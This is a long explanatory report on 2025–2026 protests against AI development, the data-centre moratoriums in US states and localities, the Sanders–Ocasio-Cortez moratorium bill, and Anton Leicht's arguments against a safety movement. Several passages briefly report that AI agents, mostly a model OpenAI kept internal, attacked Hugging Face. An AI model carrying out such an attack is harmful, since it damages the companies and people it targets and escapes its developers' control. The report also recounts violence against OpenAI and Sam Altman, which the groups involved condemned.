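Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, which inspired the group's name. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty that pauses the development of advanced general-purpose AI, and it forbids members to break the law in pursuit of one. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it has groups in more than 15 countries and has run on less than $600,000 since 2023. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

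The active core is much smaller. PauseAI's British branch costs about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. It has about 20 volunteers who spend more than three hours a month organising, and perhaps 100 who reliably attend events. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

Stop AI broke away from PauseAI in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both taken part in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members practise civil disobedience, mostly at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, by openly breaking the law and accepting arrest. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a theatre. The next month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly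 defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. The group says it removed both founders in 2025, and five people now lead it.

Pull the Plug is newer and pays more attention to the harm AI already does. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in Britain in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It combines direct action, Extinction Rebellion's usual method, with a demand for citizens' assemblies. In these, randomly chosen people would hear evidence and then make legally binding decisions about how companies may develop AI.

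Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, founded Stop the AI Race, which first marched in March 2026. At first the group asked only that the head of every major laboratory publicly promise a conditional pause. Such promises could start a joint pause if the race is an assurance game, but would achieve little if it is a prisoner's dilemma. By November the group was asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, one marcher told a reporter that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

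### From hunger strikes to marches in twenty cities

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices on 2 September 2025 that lasted more than two weeks. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, and a few other people in Britain and India joined in. Trazzi had been to a brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that pressuring a company means coming every day and "actually being annoying". In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about a collective pause. He replied "I think so", which did not commit DeepMind to anything. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) notes that Stop the AI Race mentions the interview on its website.

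| Protest in 2026 | Main organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, March | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, by Trazzi's count |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Stop the AI Race and allies | 350–400 |
| San Francisco, 17 September | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 50 US cities and campuses, 20 October | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco |
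| About 20 cities, 14 November | Stop the AI Race | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris |
| London, November | PauseAI UK | Hundreds |

These counts are rough. For the February march in London, PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. For the July march in San Francisco, rf-news' *San Francisco* gives about 350, Financial Express gives about 400, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, says only that there were hundreds.

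The July march took place days before the public learned that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had argued a year earlier in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that a movement needs a trigger event, as Chernobyl was for opponents of nuclear power. It also needs shared grievances, leaders, resources and a political opening. The attack looked like a possible trigger, but crowds in San Francisco did not grow afterwards. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters in September, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about as many in October. Both protests fell on working days, but the November march was on a Saturday, like July's, and La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* put the crowd at about 150.

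The protests did spread to more places. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched Irreplaceable in August, and it held its first big walkout two months later. Stop the AI Race held simultaneous rallies in Paris, Montreal, Berlin and other cities. Hundreds of people marched in London that month, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. After Anthropic sold shares to the public, protesters at its offices demanded a ban on AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). The attack injured nobody and its main victim was a technology company, so it may have persuaded existing campaigners to organise more without bringing many new people onto the streets.

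PauseAI UK says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people through Westminster. At that rate, 300 marchers in February 2026 would become about 10,000 by early 2029 and a million only around the end of 2032. When a commenter challenged the figure, PauseAI UK replied that nobody should take it seriously as a specific number. The February crowd also included Pull the Plug's supporters, so counting all of it overstates PauseAI's own growth. A march of a million depends on a serious AI accident frightening people into joining much faster.

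### Why people with different complaints march together

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd in London that its members disagreed about a great deal but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Illustrators had come because AI companies copy their work. Other marchers worried about jobs, data centres' water use, or extinction. An environmental group that supported the march coordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend.

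Each cause gains something from the others. People who fear extinction need more supporters, and a poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. An illustrator who joins the march gets a bigger crowd and more reporters. But the groups want quite different measures.

| Complaint | What might settle it | Effect on training stronger models |
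|---|---|---|
| Companies copy artists' work | Consent and payment | Data costs more, but training continues |
| AI replaces workers | Limits on replacement, or compensation | Companies earn less, but training continues |
| Data centres use too much water and power | Better cooling, or a different site | Some delay |
| The public has no say | Citizens' assemblies | Whatever the assemblies decide |
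| AI may cause extinction | A verified pause or a ban | Training stops |

The conflict also runs the other way, because a pause on frontier AI would leave today's image generators running and the illustrators would still lose work. One musician at the London march wanted the state to license legitimate uses of AI, which would not by itself stop companies from training stronger models. Pull the Plug's demand for a citizens' assembly is also risky for anyone who wants a pause, since the assembly could hear the evidence and vote against one.

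Da Rui and Fournes, who have an interest in saying so, say that people who came to the London march because of present harms ended the day agreeing on a pause. In the discussion below their article, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Other movements also take up AI for their own purposes. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes a protest outside Altman's house by the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, mainly over his support for Trump's tax bill.

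### Fixed demands and invisible progress

Anton Leicht, who doubted that the coalition against the federal moratorium would last, also opposes building a popular movement. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay of September 2025, addresses people who already want AI safety laws and argues that a movement would make such laws harder to get. (He has since written separately against a pause.)

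Leicht's first objection is that nobody knows exactly which rules would make AI safe, and the answer changes as companies find new ways to build it. A movement that had settled on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on a limit of 10²⁵ operations, would now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but a movement's members may regard a change of demand as betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did well because it united people with many different motives behind a single demand. Leicht thinks AI safety has no such demand, and that the modest transparency laws its advocates can agree on will not bring anybody onto the streets.

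Da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement needs one clear demand, but they think specialists can write the policy while the movement gives politicians a reason to pass it. They invited Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, to a conference in Brussels, where she agreed with them but asked for more public support. Leicht had anticipated this division of labour, and argues that a politician who hears only that people want AI regulation can pass something popular and ineffective. California's SB 53 lets companies decide what to commit to, which suggests that he is right to worry. Demanding a pause gives some protection against this, because a disclosure law clearly wouldn't meet that demand.

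Stop the AI Race replaced its demand within eight months and kept marching. This is mild evidence against Leicht's claim that movements cannot change course, though a small group with one prominent founder can do so more easily than a mass movement.

Leicht adds that AI campaigners cannot tell whether they are succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because the number of deaths showed whether they were making progress. He also warns that some apparent victories could backfire, such as a company keeping its strongest models for internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, which he could not have known about, supports this example because it came mostly from a model that OpenAI had kept internal.

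For now PauseAI counts emails, signatures and briefings, which measure its effort rather than its results. Reports of AI incidents might eventually provide a measure of results, although a fall in their number could mean that companies were having fewer accidents or that they were hiding more of them. PauseAI's most concrete results have come from letters and meetings. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its letter complaining that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, and *Time* magazine revealed that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google has not said that it did.

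### Who takes over, and who is paying

Leicht expects larger causes to capture the movement. Loss of control is too complicated an idea to draw large crowds, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and those people will gradually change what the movement asks for. PauseAI hopes to prevent this by having its national groups adopt a common charter and code of conduct, and by letting the central organisation withdraw their right to use the name.

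Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First would accept much of what Leicht fears. He told Transformer that the important protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that safety campaigners can match the industry's money and influence only by joining those causes. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will respond to whichever organised groups turn up.

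The October walkout supports both men's arguments. It took place in 50 cities and campuses, compared with about 20 cities for the treaty rallies a few weeks later, and it called for a freeze on AI development. But the protesters outside OpenAI carried signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A law on water use might satisfy many of them and would hardly affect the AI race.

Leicht also argues that wealthy funders can make a movement less persuasive. Politicians, he says, care little about an organised group's 5,000 votes and treat its members as a sign of wider public opinion. If a campaign with wealthy backers recruited those members, politicians can infer much less from them, and opponents can dismiss even the sincere ones. He attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium partly to the opposition looking genuine. He also says that senior Trump administration officials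 already watch where AI safety groups get their money.

PauseAI's supporters can reply that the sums are tiny. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports pro-AI candidates, has reported raising more than $75 million, about 125 times what PauseAI has received since 2023. Opinion polls also show public concern about AI that no campaign group has organised. Still, an official who wanted to discredit PauseAI could easily point to the Future of Life Institute's grants.

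PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to their representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes say politicians notice messages because the senders took time out of busy lives, but a message that takes a minute shows much less commitment. Giving up a Saturday to march is more convincing, which is a good reason to hold marches even when they are small.

Leicht would prefer separate organisations that speak for workers, artists or young people on their own issues. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress by campaigning against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are harder to capture or to dismiss as fronts. They helped to beat the moratorium, but they have not won a federal safety law either.

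### Extremists, and the attack on Sam Altman

Leicht's remaining objection is about the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme wing helps or harms its moderates. Few people know much about AI safety, so he expects that protesters will shape its public image and that their worst mistakes will discredit the experts.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, a leader of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence.

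On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the group said yes, he stopped posting. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

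Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious people even if nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer found that some of the warmest reactions to the attack came from social media users outside the AI safety world, which fits her argument. But if the charges are true, Moreno-Gama carried out the attack even though two peaceful groups were available to him.

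The attack harmed the movement's reputation, as Leicht had predicted, at least briefly. Journalists questioned both groups about a man neither had recruited, and Elmore, who was on her way to lobby Congress, had to spend time answering questions about him. The damage does not seem to have lasted. Three months later, San Francisco had its biggest AI march so far, and police closed streets for it.

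Experts can also distance themselves from radicals quickly. The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement, then parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the remarks.

### What research on protest has found

Social scientists have used rainfall to measure the effect of peaceful protest. On 15 April 2009 the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. They estimated that each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 additional Republican votes in the following year's House elections. At the same ratio, San Francisco's 400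 marchers would produce 2,800–5,600 additional votes. The ratio may not apply to them, though, because the Tea Party clearly favoured one of the two parties and the AI groups do not.

Violence can reverse a protest's effect. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found that they shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%.

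Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes support for moderate groups in the same movement. In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical one used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The survey had no control group, so other news could explain some of the rise.

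Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. Experiments published by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in 2020 found this effect for tactics such as blocking roads. A movement can still benefit from radicals whom the public dislikes, provided that people can tell them apart from the moderates. Leicht sets the same condition and doubts that AI safety groups can meet it. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and rf-news lists both in the coalition behind the July march. So despite its strict rules, PauseAI faces a greater risk from a radical flank than Friends of the Earth did.

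### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a popular movement to stop a race on both sides at once. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on each. Critics called the idea crude, saying it would preserve Soviet advantages and treat weapons that made war less likely the same as weapons that made it more likely. Leicht makes much the same complaint about simple demands.

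Voters liked the simplicity of the nuclear freeze proposal. Three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved it in November 1980. On 12 June 1982, about a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, about 2,500 times the turnout at San Francisco's largest AI march. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze approved it. Including city and county ballots, about 60% of some 18 million voters supported it.

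None of these votes bound the federal government. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, so members could support the freeze and still fund new weapons. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

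Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its arsenal, but Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of shorter-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much of the credit, based partly on interviews with former officials. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf studied American decisions about arms talks over several decades of the Cold War and concluded that public pressure had helped get presidents to negotiate.

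Sceptics reply that Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons. He had proposed abolishing those shorter-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze campaign reached its height, and he got his treaty only after Gorbachev had taken power and the American marches had dwindled. But hundreds of thousands of Europeans had marched against the missiles in the weeks before his proposal, so the proposal does not show what he would have done without protest. Given the timing, protesters more plausibly hastened the talks than secured the treaty.

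Talks would be a gain for the people who marched in November 2026, since they were asking two governments to start negotiating. But the freeze campaign had far more support than AI protesters have had, and its supporters feared a weapon that had already destroyed two cities.

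## The campaign to stop new data centres, and the danger of a partial pause

The most popular campaign against the AI industry opposes its data centres rather than its models. A data centre is a warehouse full of computers, and companies need very large ones to train frontier AI and run it for customers. The owner usually needs a building permit, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid. County boards and state governors can delay the computing power OpenAI will want in two years, although they have no say over how it trains a model.

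Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) counts more than 3,000 working sites in the United States in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development. Two thirds of the planned sites are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties with none yet. Between January and August, the share of adults who thought data centres were mostly bad for household energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. People who live near a data centre have similar views to people who don't, so much of the hostility probably comes from the news or from what people think of AI, rather than from noise they have heard themselves.

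The campaign has support from both left and right. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, was the first national organisation to call for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres. More than 500 groups have joined the call, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. The conservative group Humans First toured the country in the autumn to campaign against data centres, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

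### From St. Charles to Texas

St. Charles, Missouri, banned data-centre construction for a year in August 2025, one of the first American cities to do so. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reported that by March 2026 legislators in at least 11 states had proposed statewide moratoriums on construction. Vermont's proposed ban on new projects was among the longest, lasting until July 2030. By mid-April only Maine's bill had passed a legislative chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026).

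Maine's legislature voted to pause new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Twenty megawatts is enough to power 15,000 to 20,000 homes. KIRO 7's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

New York then became the first state with a moratorium on building. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year in state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause ends when the state finishes new environmental standards, and it exempts applications that officials had already accepted as complete, according to the New York Governor's Office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The legislature had passed its own bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Hochul has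 until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The bill had not yet reached her on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. New York gave up relatively little by acting first. Pew Research Center counted six planned data centres there in February, compared with 287 in Virginia.

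Texas has far more to lose. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre trying to join the state's grid. Customers waiting to connect had asked for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. The environmental regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott has since lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to keep approvals paused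 until legislators pass new laws, Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports.

Local governments have moved faster than states. In Indiana, 32 counties have passed moratoriums on building data centres, and at least 50 restrict them in some way (IPM, *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*, 2026). Voters chose new limits in 40 of the 41 local measures on November's ballots (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). State legislators have also become less eager to attract the industry. The share of data-centre bills that would create or increase incentives fell from about 32% to 11% in a year (Bernard, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, 2026).

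### Why 300 local bans have delayed so little

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, checked the local bans against individual projects. More than 300 local moratoriums and New York's order will together probably delay three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects American companies to open 38 GW in 2027, so the delayed projects are equivalent to about 6% of that capacity.

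A local moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications and leaves existing approvals alone. It delays a project only if it covers the project's land, is in force when the developer needs a permit, and lasts longer than the developer would have waited for equipment anyway. Michigan has 45 moratoriums, but they cover almost none of the data centre capacity planned there. Brownsville, Texas, removed SpaceX's site from its city limits, which exempted it from the city's own moratorium. One Pennsylvania township, however, adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied, and this pushed local approval into the following year.

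The audit leaves out the Texas permit pause, and it cannot count projects that developers never propose because they expect a fight. Sightline, another research firm, told Latitude Media (*Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*) that local resistance has become a real cause of lost projects, citing a $1 billion data centre in Michigan whose developers withdrew after months of opposition. The two firms do not necessarily contradict each other, because SemiAnalysis asked when near-term capacity will open and Sightline asked which proposals are abandoned early. A developer who gives up in one county can also apply in another.

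State pauses could matter more from 2028. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 62.2 GW of new American data-centre capacity that year, and companies have not started building most of it. The paper rates a long permit freeze in Texas as the biggest single risk to that new capacity.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) on 25 March to stop data centre construction everywhere at once. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that it had 20 co-sponsors there by November, all Democrats. The bill's opening findings cite the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and predictions of mass unemployment.

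Under the bill, a site is an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check the power and cooling without knowing what the computers do, but those criteria would also cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the definition by dividing a campus into small buildings.

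From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading of these sites could "commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites, which local moratoriums almost never require. The definition includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade. Companies could still run existing data centres and train models in them.

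The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws which ensure that:

- the federal government approves AI products before release, having checked that they do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent it from displacing them;
- any data centre built later has its community's approval, creates union jobs, receives no subsidy, does not raise anyone's electricity bill and does not harm the environment.

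One of these laws would also have to state that it ends the ban. Taken literally, some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet, since every large building does some environmental harm. In practice, Congress would decide whether its own laws were good enough, and a later Congress could repeal the ban without meeting any of the conditions. The approval rule would not cover models that companies keep internal, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

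Another clause would forbid exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The United States itself would not have such laws on the first day, so the ban would cover almost every country, including allies. It would make moving abroad harder and give other governments a reason to copy the American rules. But a country could regain access to chips by adopting the safeguards without pausing anything, and the clause would not recover chips already abroad.

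### What a national ban would slow

A rough calculation shows how much compute is at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that American data centres of all kinds used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is an average of 21 GW. Their capacity was higher, because sites rarely run at full load, and companies have built a great deal since. The calculation assumes that the country has 60 GW of capacity when a ban begins in January 2027.

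The high forecast below uses SemiAnalysis's figures of 38 GW of additions in 2027 and 62 GW in 2028. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) cites a lower estimate from another firm, SynMax, which expects only the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027 because the land at many sites has not even been cleared. The low forecast therefore uses 22 GW for 2027 and assumes half of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2028.

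| End of year | No ban, high forecast | No ban, low forecast | With the ban | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 98 GW | 82 GW | 60 GW | 27–39% |
| 2028 | 160 GW | 113 GW | 60 GW | 47–63% |

A national ban would therefore have a far larger effect than all the local ones together. Its effect on frontier AI would be smaller at first than these percentages suggest, because companies use much of their compute to serve customers and could divert some of it to training. A company that uses a quarter of its compute for training could double its training by raising that share to half, although its customers would get worse service. Researchers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If chip design continued during the ban, capability could jump when building resumed, as Bostrom warned about pauses in general.

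Construction could move abroad only slowly. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts about 50 GW of additions worldwide in 2027, with roughly 12 GW of it outside the United States. Other countries would have to build about four times as much as planned to replace the American share, and mostly without American chips if the export clause worked. Data centres also face opposition abroad. Google had to halt work on two in Finland after a local outcry, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Over five or ten years, though, a country with cheap power and a willing government could take a large share of the construction.

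### Who pays for the buildings, and who would pay for a ban

Residents' most common complaint is about electricity bills. Utilities build power stations and lines to meet expected demand and recover the cost from customers, so households may pay for equipment that only a data centre needs. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* that Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to cause more than 80% of the new demand it must meet in North Carolina. A company's promise to pay may not end the dispute. Google agreed to cover the whole cost of powering a 390-megawatt site in Indiana, but critics there still expect other customers to pay for $74 million of transmission work, according to IPM.

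Many residents also resent having had no say. Developers often negotiate in secret, and New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, wants to ban the non-disclosure agreements they use. But a statewide moratorium can override a town that wants a data centre, as Maine's would have done. Hochul's Republican opponent argued that local governments should be free to make their own deals. The principle of consent is therefore a better argument for a local veto than for a national ban.

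A construction ban would put jobs and tax revenue at risk in places like Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. The state legislature's audit commission estimated in 2024 that the industry supported 74,000 jobs there, mostly through construction. A typical building needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and only about 50 once it was running. Data centres supplied up to 31% of local government revenue in places with established markets, although the state had given up $928 million in sales tax in one year to attract them. The commission expected rising demand to add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly electricity bill by 2040.

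A ban on building would therefore destroy the most plentiful jobs first, which explains why a plumbers' and pipefitters' union attacked Hochul's order. The order halted $10 billion of development in New York, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). One SpaceX project in Texas would cost $24 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums. They Own The Narrative* (2026), a hostile account, cites an estimate that data centres and grid expansion account for a quarter of American economic growth this year. If the economy is growing by 2%, that is half a percentage point.

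If a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $40 billion to build and fill with chips, a national ban would postpone $0.9–1.5 trillion of investment in 2027 alone. By the break-even test used earlier, paying $1.5 trillion to remove 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.9%. Counting postponed investment as lost overstates the cost, but the calculation leaves out the damage that a crash in technology shares would do to everyone else.

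### Leicht's second-best argument

Anton Leicht published the essay *Press Play To Continue* the week after Sanders introduced his bill. He addresses people who already fear an AI catastrophe and argues that they should oppose a pause because a ban would make catastrophe more likely.

He thinks the present situation is better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, so governments can see who is building it. Several private companies lead the field, and competition for staff and customers puts some limits on them. Democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause would disrupt all of this, and nobody knows whether the industry that emerged afterwards would be as easy to monitor.

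His political argument is that the populist left and right agree that AI should slow down, but moderates hold the votes that a bill needs to get through the Senate. Earlier ideas that Sanders shared with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit-card interest, made no progress. Leicht expects moderates to attack the moratorium to show that they are not against technology. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, denounced it within hours.

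If a shock brought the votes together anyway, groups with larger causes would settle the details, as Leicht also predicts for a protest movement. They would have little reason to insist on export controls or limits on internal development, and no reason to wait years for a treaty. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries. Leicht therefore expects a purely domestic ban. Money, chips and researchers would then gradually move to countries where American voters have no influence, and a single large country that refused to join could become the new centre of the industry. The export clause does not reassure him, because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips.

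Economists call this a problem of the second best, in which one part of an ideal policy is missing and enacting the rest can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with no pause, 7% with an enforced treaty and 12% with an American ban alone. Campaigning for a pause then lowers the expected risk only if the treaty is more than two thirds as likely to result as the ban alone. If the ban alone would instead cut the risk to 9%, the objection fails, because campaigning lowers the risk whichever result it brings.

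Leicht also doubts that a radical demand would help moderates here, because he sees no moderate group that wants a gentler pause. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build a market for independent audits, and legislate narrowly on whatever problems the auditors find.

### The reply, and what the facts can settle

A supporter of a pause answered Leicht's essay point by point. The critic wrote that a pause is meant to buy time for safety work, while Leicht treats it as exchanging the present path for a random one. The present path does not look fortunate to someone who thinks that nobody has solved the central safety problem, or that competition between several companies drives the race. The critic added that it hardly matters which country leads if the race ends in extinction. The critic also expected the national security establishment to resist a purely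 American ban, so that a president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. According to the critic, some people who fear extinction would welcome the delay from a data-centre ban even without the other parts of a pause, and audits are of little use without a plan for what happens if the auditors conclude that only a halt would be safe.

Leicht conceded that he had not properly explained why a pause would resemble a fresh draw. AI companies might not survive a long halt, he argued, because they depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Other people would still know that advanced AI was possible, and would look for ways to build it with less compute and less visibility. He found the prediction about national security officials too convenient, because it assumes they would be strong enough to delay a popular ban for years but not strong enough to kill the idea of a pause.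 He agreed that a movement against AI will grow whatever he writes, but he fears that people worried about extinction will damage their own cause by joining it, without gaining enough influence to shape its demands.

Part of this dispute is about votes, and Leicht underestimated how quickly pauses on building could spread beyond the populists. In July, New Mexico legislators proposed a pause that colleagues called "dead on arrival", yet by December the incoming governor had promised to impose one on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Neither Hochul nor Abbott belongs to the populist wing he had in mind. Hawley, who does, called for a moratorium on data centres after his party's losses in November, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports.

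Leicht's prediction about the content of such pauses has been much more accurate. The orders in New York and Texas concern power, water and local communities, and neither depends on making AI safer. Bills in Congress have a similar focus. The House voted 417–3 for a bill that asks state regulators to consider making data centres pay for their own power supply, but Senate Democrats blocked it because it was voluntary (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). In November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a broader bill that would make companies pay. Greenwood notes that it would also speed up federal approval of energy projects, so it could both address the residents' complaint and help companies build sooner. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico legislators behind the original proposal, already fears that late supporters of a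 moratorium will weaken the rules that follow it.

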